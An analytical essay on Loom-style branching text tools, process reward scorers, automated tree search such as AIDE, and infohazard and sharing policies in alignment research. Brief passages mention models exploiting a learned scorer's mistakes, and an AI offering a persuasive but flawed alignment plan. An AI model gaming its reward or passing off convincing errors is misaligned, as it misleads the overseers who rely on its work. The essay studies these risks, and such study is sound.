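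Lightman and colleagues also had an alignment reason for the work. They argued that rewarding steps people endorse is safer than rewarding only the outcome, which a model might reach by bad means. Safer methods sometimes reduce performance, a loss known as an alignment tax. This one improved performance, making the tax negative, and the researchers hoped this would encourage companies to adopt it. By *Cyborgism*'s definition, though, anything that makes a model solve more problems is capabilities research, whatever its purpose.

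Any group of Loom users that saved its trees could easily collect as much data as OpenAI's 800,000 ratings. At the reading speed assumed earlier, one person makes 240 choices a day among five continuations each, which gives 1,200 judged continuations. Matching OpenAI's total would take one person about 670 days, or a hundred researchers about a week.

Loom users' choices would be much less reliable data, however. A user may pass over a correct continuation because she prefers another's direction or style. OpenAI's labellers could see the correct final answer, and before the main phase they had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of a set of test questions. Someone judging an argument about alignment has no known correct answer to check against, so a scorer trained on her choices would learn what she likes more easily than what is true.

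Researchers have since reduced the human role. Khalifa and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, call the need for human ratings or known answers the main obstacle to training such scorers at scale. Their method has a model check each step several times independently and combines the verdicts into a rating. *PRO-Step* (2026) describes a scorer for systems that search for documents before they answer, with a model doing the rating. People were involved only at the end, when the research team rated 50 of the model's worked attempts and agreed with its ratings on 84% of steps.

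*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that a system trained against a learned scorer can learn to exploit its mistakes, and that people can't easily see why the scorer gave a particular score. The paper replaces the learned scorer with fixed checks that a program can carry out, such as whether a step's output has the required form. These checks can verify structure, but they can't judge whether an idea is good.

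### Did Loom influence the mainstream methods?

People close to Loom built their own automated search. John David Pressman, who publishes code as JD-P, made a set of tools called MiniHF. According to Starlog, a site with articles about software projects, MiniHF consists of a web interface for generating text and collecting data, a Monte Carlo tree search called Weave that improves the text, and scripts for training both the generator and its scorer. *Cyborgism* warned about this progression from an interface to saved data to automatic selection, and Pressman followed it openly.

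JD-P (2024) posted code for an agent that writes its next actions as blocks of Python and uses Weave to choose among candidate blocks. By default, Weave generates 16 candidates at a time for each block, keeps a single branch and looks at most three levels ahead. A list of questions for each type of block guides the scoring. According to comments in the code, ordinary program logic handles subjective judgements poorly, so the agent uses a "logit evaluator", which relies on the probabilities a model gives to possible answers. The comments credit janus with the idea of a "diegetic interface", a setting (here a long Python file) in which the model's text makes sense as part of the document.

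*First Cloth* (2026) shows the first output of coloom, a newer Loom-like program in which a human, the base version of GPT-4 and Claude all add to the same tree. Claude wrote coloom's back end in a day from a plan that a person had drawn up with another model. The test tree has only four nodes, so *First Cloth* shows little beyond how easily people can now build such interfaces.

The mainstream methods seem to have different origins. Yao and colleagues trace Tree of Thoughts to Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who from the 1950s described problem solving as a search through a tree of possibilities. They compare their way of scoring partial solutions with the scoring in Deep Blue and AlphaGo, the programs that beat champions at chess and Go. Programmers wrote Deep Blue's rules for judging a position, AlphaGo learned its own, and Tree of Thoughts has a language model reason in words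 about each partial solution. Their reference list includes neither Loom nor janus.

Lightman and colleagues don't cite Loom or janus either. The closest work in their reference list is a 2020 paper on collaborative storytelling with language models. They cite it for rejection sampling, a term janus uses for choosing by hand. Other projects refer directly to game-playing programs. SourcePulse's *LLM_Tree_Search* describes a framework for guiding and training language models as "AlphaZero-like", after the successor to AlphaGo.

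Missing citations don't rule out influence, because people also pick up ideas in conversation and on social media. Reynolds and McDonell had also described language models as generators of branching texts two years before Tree of Thoughts. But tree search with a learned scorer existed before GPT-3, and Weave borrowed Monte Carlo tree search. These papers show that game-playing search influenced the Loom community, but they don't show influence in the other direction.

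The methods from games haven't transferred smoothly to language. *Applying Tree Search Techniques to Language Models*, by at2005, discusses DeepSeek's limited success with Monte Carlo tree search when it developed its reasoning model R1. One suggested cause is that the team used UCT rather than a variant called pUCT, which gives a larger bonus to moves the model already thinks likely. When tree search does work, developers can train the model on the results. *Tree Search Distillation for Language Models Using PPO*, by AI Paper Delta, describes using tree search to find strong lines of reasoning, then training the model to prefer them. Every user of the model then benefits, as happened with written reasoning steps.

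### Search over machine-learning code

Capabilities researchers can use the same procedure on their own work. *AIDE* (Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that builds a tree of machine-learning solutions. Each node is a complete Python script, and each branch is an attempt to improve it. The program searches for the script with the highest measured score, such as accuracy on data not used for training.

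AIDE first has a language model write several different draft scripts. If a script crashes, the model tries to repair it, up to a limit. Otherwise AIDE picks the best working script and asks the model for one small change, such as a different training method, so that any difference in score can be traced to that change. The model sees a short summary of earlier attempts and their scores instead of the whole history. At the end, AIDE returns the highest-scoring script.

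Jiang and colleagues tested AIDE on 16 contests from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model for a dataset. Using GPT-4 Turbo, AIDE beat 51% of human competitors on average. A person directing ChatGPT with the same model beat 41%. That comparison favours AIDE, because the person stopped as soon as ChatGPT produced a valid entry, while AIDE kept improving its own. Most of the tasks cost less than $1.50 in model use.

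MLE-Bench, OpenAI's larger collection of Kaggle contests, gives a cleaner comparison. On its easier contests, OpenAI's model o1-preview won a medal 7.6% of the time by itself and 36.4% of the time inside AIDE. Part of the gain came from a rise in the share of entries that followed the rules, from 64% to 92%. *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026) takes AIDE's success as a sign that scaffolding is as critical as the model's intelligence for complex engineering.

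METR ran AIDE on seven AI research tasks, such as fine-tuning a small language model and speeding up a kernel, a short program that runs on a graphics chip. Within six hours, AIDE scored higher on average than human experts because it could try many more versions. On the kernel task, it found a faster solution than any of nine experts managed in 64 hours. With more time, however, the experts overtook it on average. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to AIDE always improving the current best script, which can leave it stuck on a mediocre approach. AIDE also did worse on large codebases and where a single improvement took several steps.

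All these results used models from 2024, and the method has spread since. Antoniades, Örwall and colleagues (2024) built SWE-Search, which adds Monte Carlo tree search to software-writing agents, because ordinary agents work in sequence and can't return to an earlier point when an approach fails. In 2026 many programmers run a simpler loop that keeps a change whenever it improves a score, based on a public program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Clauday's *Loop Daily* (2026), a digest of social-media posts, reports people using the loop to search for prompts and design web pages, and concludes that "you can't autoresearch what you can't evaluate". Such posts are weak evidence of how well the loop works, but they agree with the ten-step example.

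### Work with a test and work without one

AIDE's method needs a target that a program can measure and that stays the same throughout the search. Much capabilities research has one, such as how fast a model trains, how well it predicts held-out text or how many test questions it answers correctly, and a lab can measure it for thousands of variants. A theorist who asks whether a definition of honesty covers the cases that matter can rely only on her own judgement, and she may later decide that she asked the wrong question. janus almost always expects the purpose of a text to change while writing it, so an automatic search would end up optimising for something its user no longer wanted.

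This asymmetry gives hand steering more value in alignment. A capabilities researcher with a good test has little reason to read five continuations every two minutes, since a program can judge variants for her overnight. The theorist can't do this. If she picks out the right step 80% of the time when it is among the continuations, ten steps take her 20 minutes and succeed 8% of the time. She therefore needs more than four hours of reading per success, and has to recognise the success when it comes. This is slow, but a tool that helps her do it gives her something she can't get from a test.

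Automating the choice of branches reverses the advantage in favor of fields that already have a scorer. Once the tree, the batches and the prompts exist, these fields can add their scorer immediately. The swap takes little work. For example, *MLE-Dojo* (2025), a training environment for machine-learning agents, replaced AIDE's score with its own, such as a ranking against human competitors, without changing the core of the search. The theorist can install the same software, but without a scorer it only generates more text for her to read.

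In the earlier example with Amdahl's law, a text tool sped up 20% of a capabilities project and 70% of an alignment project, and a/c was 1.38. Suppose automated search also doubles the speed of another 50% of the capabilities project. Both projects then run 1.54 times as fast, and the ratio falls to 1. These shares are invented, and the gain would be smaller for a lab that is short of chips, because every score requires an experiment. But in this example, automated search would remove the advantage the tool gave alignment when a person chose the branches, without changing what the theorist can do.

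The line between problems with cheap tests and problems without them only roughly matches the line between capabilities and alignment research. Some alignment problems, such as flattery, do have tests, as in the experiment by Chen and colleagues, and automated search helps with those as much as it helps capabilities research. Capabilities researchers also have questions that no cheap test can settle, such as which approach deserves the next large training run, and they could use hand steering for those.

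Even a measured score can mislead. Suppose a program tests 100 changes that do nothing, and noise moves each result by about 0.2 points. On average, the best of them will appear to raise the score by about 0.5 points. A lab can catch this by measuring again on new data, as Jiang and colleagues did with a test set that AIDE never optimised against. A theorist who has picked the most persuasive of 100 arguments has no new data to test it on, though a colleague who hasn't seen the other 99 would be some help.

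### Scorers for ideas

People have tried to automate scoring for work without a right answer, usually by asking a model to judge it. Yao and colleagues had GPT-4 write a short passage of four paragraphs, each ending with a given random sentence. The model drafted five plans, voted for the best, wrote five passages from that plan and voted again. GPT-4 rated the results 7.56 out of 10 for coherence, compared with 6.93 when it planned and wrote once. In a blind comparison of 100 pairs, some of the team preferred the passage produced by search in 41 and the other in 21, and saw little difference in the rest.

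This is a much smaller improvement than on the Game of 24. Asking the model to revise one passage several times, with no tree, raised its rating to 7.67, slightly above the search. Coherence is also easier to judge than whether an argument about alignment is sound, because a reader can judge coherence from the text alone, while an argument that reads well can still rest on a false assumption.

Goedecke makes a similar distinction in *MCTS and LLMs*. He finds the combination of Monte Carlo tree search and language models exciting for mathematics, and perhaps for generating code or video, but he doesn't see how it would lead to a general planner that outperforms people.

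Model reviewers have been better at rejecting bad work than at improving it. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, the AI reviewers never recommended accepting a draft, but an automated search needs a scorer that can tell which of several weak drafts is worth continuing.

Mathematics is a partial exception. The proof assistants that Demski wanted to connect to models come close to the perfect scorer in the table. Alignment theorists who state their ideas as theorems can therefore automate the search for proofs. They still have to judge whether a theorem is useful for understanding real AI systems, and the hardest part of the work is then often choosing the definitions.

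Researchers could test a scorer for ideas on past disagreements in alignment research. They would collect pairs of opposing arguments, one of which later turned out to be wrong, and count how often the scorer preferred the better one. Few disagreements have been settled clearly enough, and a model may have read how each one ended, so researchers would have to use those settled after the model's training data ends, which leaves even fewer. Capabilities research has more examples because companies keep records of which proposed experiments worked. A company could train a scorer on its own results before alignment theorists had enough examples to test one.

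## What rules were made for sharing prompts and interfaces, and do they reduce risk?

Alignment researchers who write rules about secrecy rely on the idea of an infohazard, or information hazard. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined it as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. *Types of information hazards* lists the kinds he distinguished, and three of them fit a tool like Loom. Its source code could be a data hazard, because someone could copy the details. The idea of generating many continuations and keeping the best could be an idea hazard, which can cause harm even without the details. An attention hazard arises when someone draws notice to something already known, for example by posting an impressive demonstration of a public program. Keeping the source code closed guards against only the data hazard.

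### Conjecture's policy

Conjecture's infohazard policy was about two months old when janus deferred to it in September 2022. The company published it on its website as *Information Hazard Policy* (2022) and, with a longer explanation, on LessWrong as *Internal Infohazard Policy*. It covers information that speeds up the arrival of AGI. Conjecture thought its alignment projects were certain to uncover such information, so its staff needed a way to handle it.

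Staff give every project one of three labels:

- Secret, which means that only people named on a list may know about it.
- Private, which means that certain groups may know, such as everyone at Conjecture or at another alignment organisation.
- Public, which means that anyone may know.

At Conjecture, each secret or private project has an access document that lists who knows about it and which details they have agreed to share more widely. An appointed coordinator, Connor Leahy, has access to all of these projects and settles doubts. Anyone may ask him to make a new project secret, and he has to justify a refusal. Any project that could conceivably lead to capabilities progress starts out secret. To make a secret project private, all its members and Leahy must agree. To make a private project public, all its members and a strong majority of trusted outsiders must agree. Conjecture was considering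 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, among others, as these outsiders.

Conjecture's staff sign non-disclosure agreements, and anyone who leaks on purpose loses their job, including senior leaders. Honest mistakes are normally forgiven. Conjecture designed these rules to prevent accidental leaks and left protection against spies to a later policy.

Its main argument for limiting who knows a secret is that a leak becomes more likely as more people know it. If each person keeps the company's secrets with probability p, and people leak independently, all n people keep them with probability pⁿ. Conjecture calculated this for 30 people, and the other columns use the same formula.

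| Chance that one person keeps the secrets | 5 people know | 30 people know | 100 people know |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 74% | 37% |
| 95% | 77% | 21% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 59% | 4% | almost 0 |

The last column matters most for a research tool, because cyborgism was supposed to help a field, and a hundred users would be a modest part of one. Even if each of them is 99% likely to keep a secret, somebody will probably reveal it. If each is 95% likely to keep it, the chance that nobody reveals it falls below half once 14 people know.

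The formula overstates the danger in one respect, because it counts every leak as a disaster, and most people who hear about a tree-shaped text editor will never train a model. It also leaves out time. Conjecture notes elsewhere in the policy that a secret is easier to keep for a month than for ten years, and the earlier example of a tool that doubles both speeds required keeping a secret for ten years.

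### What counts as hazardous?

One LessWrong reader wanted help deciding whether to treat an idea as hazardous, and why. They called Conjecture's policy more of a process document because, apart from a short list of examples, it leaves that judgement to project leads and the coordinator.

Three of the list's five entries are leaks of code, techniques or theory that make networks train faster. The other two are letting outsiders know that Conjecture uses, or is interested in using, a published technique for faster training. These two are attention hazards in Bostrom's sense, and including them was perceptive. But all five entries concern training, and neither chain-of-thought prompting nor Loom makes networks train faster.

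Suppose a Conjecture researcher in 2022 had noticed that a base model gives better ideas when prompted with a seminar transcript than when asked directly. The five examples would have let her tell anyone, but the rule that anything conceivably useful for capabilities starts out secret would have kept her from telling anyone outside the project. A scenario attached to the policy lets staff discuss an idea freely if it helps alignment and the chance of a capabilities boost is very small. Conjecture gives no number for "very small", so whether she could share the idea would have depended on whom she asked. The chance itself is also hard to estimate, and in 2020 few people would have guessed it correctly for step-by-step prompting.

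Conjecture acknowledged that it might want to hide other kinds of information later, and said it should then extend the policy explicitly. It also promised a review every quarter. A commenter asked for a follow-up after six months, and said Conjecture might have trouble giving one without leaking something.

The policy's examples don't cover a practical problem with prompts. Conjecture advises staff to share secrets by word of mouth and keep them out of writing where possible, but a person can't use Loom without writing. With a commercial model, the software also sends each prompt to the company that runs the model. socketteer's instructions for the original program call for an access key from OpenAI or a similar provider. An alignment group that sends its unpublished ideas to OpenAI puts them on a leading capabilities lab's computers, whatever the contract says about how the provider may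 use the text. Running a model on one's own machine avoids this but means using a weaker model.

Secrecy also slows work down, as Conjecture accepted. It estimated that 99% of ideas are "brain food" whose entire value lies in sharing them. A commenter from Lightcone, the organisation behind LessWrong, expected the approval steps to be slower than they looked. Outside experts might take months to answer rather than the expected days, so the commenter suggested getting them to promise an answer within a month. The commenter also thought the coordinator should decide within hours whether a researcher may share something private with a particular person, and that at least one other person should know everything the coordinator knows, because strategic decisions are hard to make alone.

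Another reader noticed that requiring unanimous agreement makes it hard to release secrets held by many people. If each member would agree to share a project with 95% probability, and they decide independently, three members all agree 86% of the time and twenty members only 36% of the time. By the leak formula, twenty people who are each 95% reliable keep a secret only 36% of the time. So as a group grows, its secrets become more likely to leak and harder to release deliberately.

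### EleutherAI's looser practice

Leahy's earlier group, EleutherAI, faced the same problem with far less control. It is a volunteer community that builds open-source language models and holds much of its discussion in public channels. According to *Navigating the Open Source AI Landscape*, Leahy argued in 2021 for releasing models like GPT-3 because safety researchers needed to see inside them. He also said that trying to keep the technology from bad actors was futile because well-funded groups could easily replicate it. In February 2022 the community released GPT-NeoX-20B, then the largest open-source language model.

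Leahy has since insisted that EleutherAI never had a rule of publishing everything. It wouldn't release a model that beat the best existing ones or was larger than any before it, and it delayed or withheld some discoveries because they were hazardous. But he said that handling discoveries this way in a public community was "tricky to say the least". Conjecture's policy of not publishing by default was meant to fix that by requiring a decision before each release. Leahy wanted time to think first because information can't be taken back once it spreads.

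EleutherAI could apply its test to models because their size and scores are easy to compare with those of the best models available. Prompts and interfaces are harder to compare this way because their effects depend on the model and the user, and may not be measured for years. Conjecture's default works better for them, since staff can hold something back without knowing how hazardous it is. But staff must eventually decide whether to share it, and by then they are no better informed than EleutherAI was.

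Leahy's 2021 argument about replication was more persuasive for interfaces like Loom than for models like GPT-NeoX-20B, which took specialised skills and many chips to train.

### What happened to Loom

Reynolds and McDonell described a branching interface for GPT-3 in their 2021 paper on models as multiverse generators. The original program's repository dates from 12 February 2021, according to Ecosyste.ms, a service that indexes public code. The paper and the repository both existed more than a year before Conjecture had a policy, and the policy wasn't retroactive.

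Closed versions came later. In *The Compleat Cybornaut*, an introduction for newcomers published three months after *Cyborgism*, ukc10014, Jozdien and Kees (2023) describe Bonsai as Conjecture's intellectual property. They say the old Python program and Worldspider, an add-on for a popular code editor, are easier to get, and they expect people to settle eventually on an open successor.

One of the soft barriers in *Cyborgism* was not to release "plug and play" systems. In the month it appeared, a programmer created a new version of Loom as an add-on for the note-taking program Obsidian. Ecosyste.ms' *loom(sidian)* gives the date as 18 February 2023 and reproduces the programmer's description of it as easier to use and extend than the original. The add-on is very close to plug and play, since anyone can install it from Obsidian's own store and press two keys to get a batch of continuations.

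| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2021 | Programmers create the repository of the original Loom |
| July 2022 | Conjecture publishes its infohazard policy |
| February 2023 | Kees and janus propose soft barriers; another programmer starts the Obsidian version |
| May 2023 | *The Compleat Cybornaut* describes Bonsai as proprietary and expects an open successor |
| May 2024 | Someone starts another public tree-writing tool in the style of Loom, called weave |
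| 2026 | Claude writes the back end of coloom in a day |

The May 2024 weave listed on Ecosyste.ms is a separate program from Pressman's search tool of the same name. Development of the original Loom also continued, and its instructions now cover Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024.

Conjecture may well have kept Bonsai's code private, but other people could build tools that did the same things, so this kept little secret. It isn't clear that secrecy was the goal, since companies also keep software closed for commercial reasons. The term "proprietary" describes ownership and doesn't imply that the software is dangerous.

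Keeping newer versions of the tool private also hurt alignment researchers. People whom *Cyborgism* had persuaded to try the method had only the worst version unless they asked janus for a newer one. The builders also lost whatever they could have learned from those users, although short feedback loops between users and designers were one of janus's five principles.

Loom did not attract a rush of users. By April 2024 the original version had 959 stars on GitHub, which are users' bookmarks, and in August 2024 the Obsidian version had 158. Stars are a poor measure of use, but these counts suggest that Loom was mostly a hobbyist tool. Perhaps most capabilities researchers never heard of it, or tried it and went back to their coding assistants. Low demand probably did more than any rule to keep it out of capabilities research. That fits the trade-off Kees and janus expected, in which barriers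 work best for the tools that help least.

Their own side also made it harder to maintain the remaining barrier, the difficulty of the skill. *The Compleat Cybornaut*, with Kees as co-author, passes on some of what janus learned by trial and error. It advises setting the model's temperature, which controls how random its choices are, between 0.5 and slightly above 1. It also suggests generating five to ten continuations at each step near the start of a tree and fewer than three later on. It mentions a hoped-for library of prompts for fiction, philosophy, alignment and other subjects, so that people who know their field wouldn't have to spend hours coaxing useful work out of the model. All of this helps alignment researchers, but it also helps everyone else learn the skill faster, which shows how hard it is to recruit people to a field while keeping its skills scarce.

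janus did something similar on a smaller scale, recommending a particular base model on the Effective Altruism Forum to anyone who wanted creative output. janus added that it takes more imaginative prompting and more choosing among outputs than an assistant does.

### Should such tools be open?

The alignment researcher Tamsin Leake makes the most direct argument for secrecy. Leake thinks that nearly all ideas about AI are hazardous to spread, and that people should share them privately with trusted alignment researchers or not at all. The argument is that aligning a superintelligence is harder than building one, and that many more people, with more money, are trying to build one. Leake would therefore judge a piece of work by whether it helps alignment more than capabilities, and expects that it almost never does.

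Leake also rejects two common excuses. The first is that an idea is already public. Leake argues that this is a matter of degree, so if 85% of the people who could use an idea know it, telling more of them still does some harm. The second is that one's own contribution is too small to matter, and Leake replies that a small push in the wrong direction is still in the wrong direction.

By the break-even arithmetic, this argument is sound as far as it goes, since small effects add up. It is weaker on the alternative to sharing publicly. Leake admits that there is no infrastructure for sharing research privately and recommends not sharing research until there is, while granting that this would make alignment harder to solve. If alignment researchers stop learning from one another, a falls too. Leake replies that they need outside ideas less than capabilities researchers do, because people who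 choose alignment tend to be better at working out what they need. Leake offers no evidence for this assumption, which is flattering to alignment researchers.

Leake applied the same reasoning to cyborg tools in the comments on *(draft) Cyborg software should be open (?)*. The programmer who wrote this LessWrong post was building such a tool and wanted to know whether to publish it. They argued that the abilities of a person working with a model are mostly locked behind poor interfaces. Politicians, journalists and funders judge AI by what they see people do with it, so public debate falls behind what is already possible. The programmer called this discourse lag and wrote a formula for it:

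lag = model capability × (amplification by the best possible interface − amplification by current interfaces).

Suppose a model has a capability of 10, in arbitrary units. The best possible interface would triple it to 30, but the interfaces people use multiply it by only 1.5, to 15. A release that raised the multiplier from 1.5 to 2.5 would shrink the lag from 15 to 5, and the same release would matter more for a stronger model.

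| Model capability | Current interfaces | What people can do now | What is possible | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | × 1.5 | 15 | 30 | 15 |
| 10 | × 2.5 | 25 | 30 | 5 |
| 20 | × 1.5 | 30 | 60 | 30 |
| 20 | × 2.5 | 50 | 60 | 10 |

On this view, keeping good interfaces secret makes the eventual shock worse, and the programmer compared it to a dam. Sooner or later somebody will build the better interface, perhaps with an AI's help, and people will then face a level of power they had no chance to discuss or prepare for. Openness would let warnings, funding and institutions keep pace.

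The formula leaves out the spillover to capabilities research. The lag shrinks because the third column rises, from 15 to 25 in the first pair of rows. The same rise that benefits the debate also lets capabilities researchers do more. Nobody can measure the lag, because nobody knows what the best possible interface would do.

Publishing a tool may also be a slow way to inform the public. Step-by-step prompting drew little notice on public forums until researchers published scores in 2022, and policymakers are unlikely to install an Obsidian add-on to learn what a model can do. A trusted tester could inform them sooner by running a model with the best interface available and publishing the score, while keeping the interface private. The score would still be an attention hazard, as the 2022 papers were, but companies would have to find the method themselves.

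The programmer's case is stronger if the companies already have good interfaces of their own, because a public release would then show the public more while giving the companies almost nothing new. The companies are more likely to have such interfaces now than when the programmer wrote the draft, since OpenAI and Anthropic run agents inside software that outsiders can't use. In that case, a demonstration of the companies' tools would inform the public most, and an independent programmer can't provide one.

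Leake answered that openness about what AI can do will frighten some people and lead others to build it. Leake thought the second reaction probably does more damage, because one reckless builder is enough to kill everyone and the frightened people would struggle to stop them all. Without publicity, Leake argued, the knowledge goes mostly to people who already think hard about AI and are more likely to be careful with it. Leake agreed that the knowledge would spread widely eventually, but wanted to use the time before it did. The programmer objected that a cyborg tool isn't a powerful AI and doesn't change the model, but Leake's argument applied to anything that helps someone build a powerful AI.

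Under the earlier formula for early release, publishing a tool that makes capabilities research 5% faster, and that the industry would otherwise have found two years later, brings dangerous AI about five weeks sooner. Openness is worthwhile if the better-informed debate saves more than five weeks, for instance by getting treaty talks started a few months earlier. The five weeks don't include the effect of publicity drawing in new builders, and if it draws in many, openness does more harm than good. The two sides disagree about how audiences react, and neither had evidence on that.

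The programmer conceded that good tools help people stumble on insights that later speed up AI research. Their example was OpenAI's o1, which they said built on a prompting trick that somebody had found by playing around. The link from hobbyists to o1 is doubtful, so they may have conceded more than the history supports. They also accepted that people can delay the release of hidden ability. By the end, they thought it was bad that such tools help both alignment and capabilities research, and that a tool should overwhelmingly favour alignment before they published its code. A later post returned to the benefits of sharing, but the programmer said they had found it too hard to think about which side gains more.

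The draft also mentions a motive for sharing that is unrelated to risk, which is that the programmer could ask for donations only by showing people what they had made. A company can pay its staff to work in secret, but independent researchers often have to publish to earn a living. A norm of secrecy therefore burdens them most unless someone funds unpublished work.

### Publishing to prevent convincing mistakes

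Demski (2025), in *Anti-Slop Interventions?*, argued for publishing some work that others would keep secret. A colleague had worried that future AI systems will read everything safety researchers publish, and that almost any of it could help those systems if they turn out to be hostile. janus had raised the related concern that people who describe GPT's habits or post samples of its writing, as Loom users do when they post their trees, make later models more likely to recognise their own text as a model's.

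Demski disagreed with his colleague. He compared humanity to a group crossing unfamiliar country, whose members can't split up and will share a fate. If most of them like jumping off cliffs, it's best not to point out the nearest one, but much other information helps everybody. For each piece of work, he would ask whether publishing it raises or lowers the chance that the group goes badly off course.

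Demski most feared a mistake involving what he calls slop, AI output that looks right but isn't. Following the alignment researcher John Wentworth, he imagined a company that asks an early, useful AI how to align a much stronger one. The AI produces a plausible plan with a flaw that nobody notices, and the company goes ahead. He had seen such flaws become harder to spot in his own subject. Claude 3.5 was the first model whose proofs fooled him for a while, and o1's took him even longer to refute, though they too assumed what they were meant to prove.

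He wanted models that correct their mistakes instead of defending them, know the limits of their knowledge and apply what they know consistently. Companies want such models too, so he thought the interests of safety and capabilities researchers coincide here. He also thought safety researchers might therefore publish work on these problems that they would otherwise have withheld. One of his candidates for publication was logical induction, a mathematical theory of reasoning under uncertainty about logic. People he knew had long thought it risky to show the industry how to use it.

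A commenter replied that an AI that produces slop is an AI that doesn't work very well. Its ideas for improving itself should be as bad as its ideas for safety, so reducing slop means making AI more powerful and hoping it helps with alignment before it becomes dangerous. Another reader argued that if a piece of work brings useful and dangerous abilities forward by the same day, alignment researchers gain nothing they couldn't get by waiting for the better models.

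Demski answered that companies can quickly test whether a proposed improvement works now, but not whether it causes trouble months later. They therefore discard bad ideas for capabilities, while hidden long-term mistakes pile up. This is a good reason to expect sloppy AI to help more with capabilities than with long-term safety, and it fits the results on agents, which did well wherever a test could score them. But it doesn't establish that work on slop can be separated from capabilities. Demski's argument also depends on how the companies behave. It is much better for an AI to admit that it doesn't know whether a plan is safe, but only if the company listens. He conceded that if the leading companies would carry on regardless, it would be a bad idea to share with them almost any insight useful for capabilities.

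For human-steered tools, Demski's test would favour publishing what people learn about spotting convincing errors in a batch of continuations, because that knowledge addresses the failure he worried about. But automated search lacks this knowledge, and a company could train a scorer to use the same signs of error.

### Restricting the model instead of the tool

A base model is much harder to rebuild than Loom, so a company that controls the model can enforce rules that toolmakers can't. *The Compleat Cybornaut* warned that companies might release fewer strong base models. A commenter quoted OpenAI's notes for applicants to its researcher programme, which offered the base version of GPT-4 to a limited number of people studying alignment or the risks and impact of AI. The commenter hoped applicants would report whether they got access and whether the limits allowed Loom, which uses far more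 of a model's output than ordinary chat does.

OpenAI's programme giving approved researchers access to the GPT-4 base model comes closer than any other rule here to what cyborgism needed, because it selects people by what they study. Leaks also weaken it less. An approved researcher can explain Loom to a friend in an afternoon, but she can't give the friend GPT-4, and OpenAI can withdraw her access. However, OpenAI's own capabilities researchers presumably had the base model too, so the programme gave alignment researchers an advantage over people at other companies but not over one of the strongest capabilities teams in the world.

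In 2026 Anthropic restricted its model Mythos, granting access through a programme called Glasswing. According to the blog of Winsome Marketing, a security firm outside the programme, Vidoc, reproduced several of the most alarming software flaws that Mythos had found. It used two publicly available models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, inside an open-source agent, for less than $30 per scan. The source is a marketing blog reporting someone else's work, and a flaw is easier to find once someone has announced that such flaws exist. Still, the episode suggests that good prompts and scaffolds can help an older model recover part of what a company withholds. The blog also describes OpenMythos, public code that it counts as another attempt to get past the restriction. The code comes without trained weights, the numbers that a model learns, and training them would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.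 People who want to copy Loom face no comparable obstacle.

| Rule | What it restricts | Who gets access | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjecture's policy | Projects, code and ideas | Named people or agreed groups | Its examples leave out prompts and interfaces |
| EleutherAI's practice | Models beyond the frontier, some discoveries | Everyone gets the rest | A public community can't easily contain a discovery |
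| Soft barriers in *Cyborgism* | Demonstrations and easy-to-use tools | People who seek them out | Others rebuild the tool |
| Leake's proposal | Nearly all ideas about AI | Trusted alignment researchers | No private channel for sharing |
| OpenAI's GPT-4 base access | A model | Approved researchers on alignment and AI's impact | The company's own staff are inside the barrier |
| Anthropic's Mythos access | A model | Members of a programme | Scaffolds around public models recover some of the results |

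None of these rules fits saved Loom trees well, although the trees may deserve protection more than the code does. A programmer can rebuild the interface quickly, but collecting enough human choices to train a scorer takes far longer. A group that wanted to slow the automation of its own method could publish the program and keep the record of its choices private. Conjecture's access documents would work for this, since files are much easier to guard than ideas. Alignment researchers would lose little, because a tree helps its owner far more than it helps a colleague who reads it.
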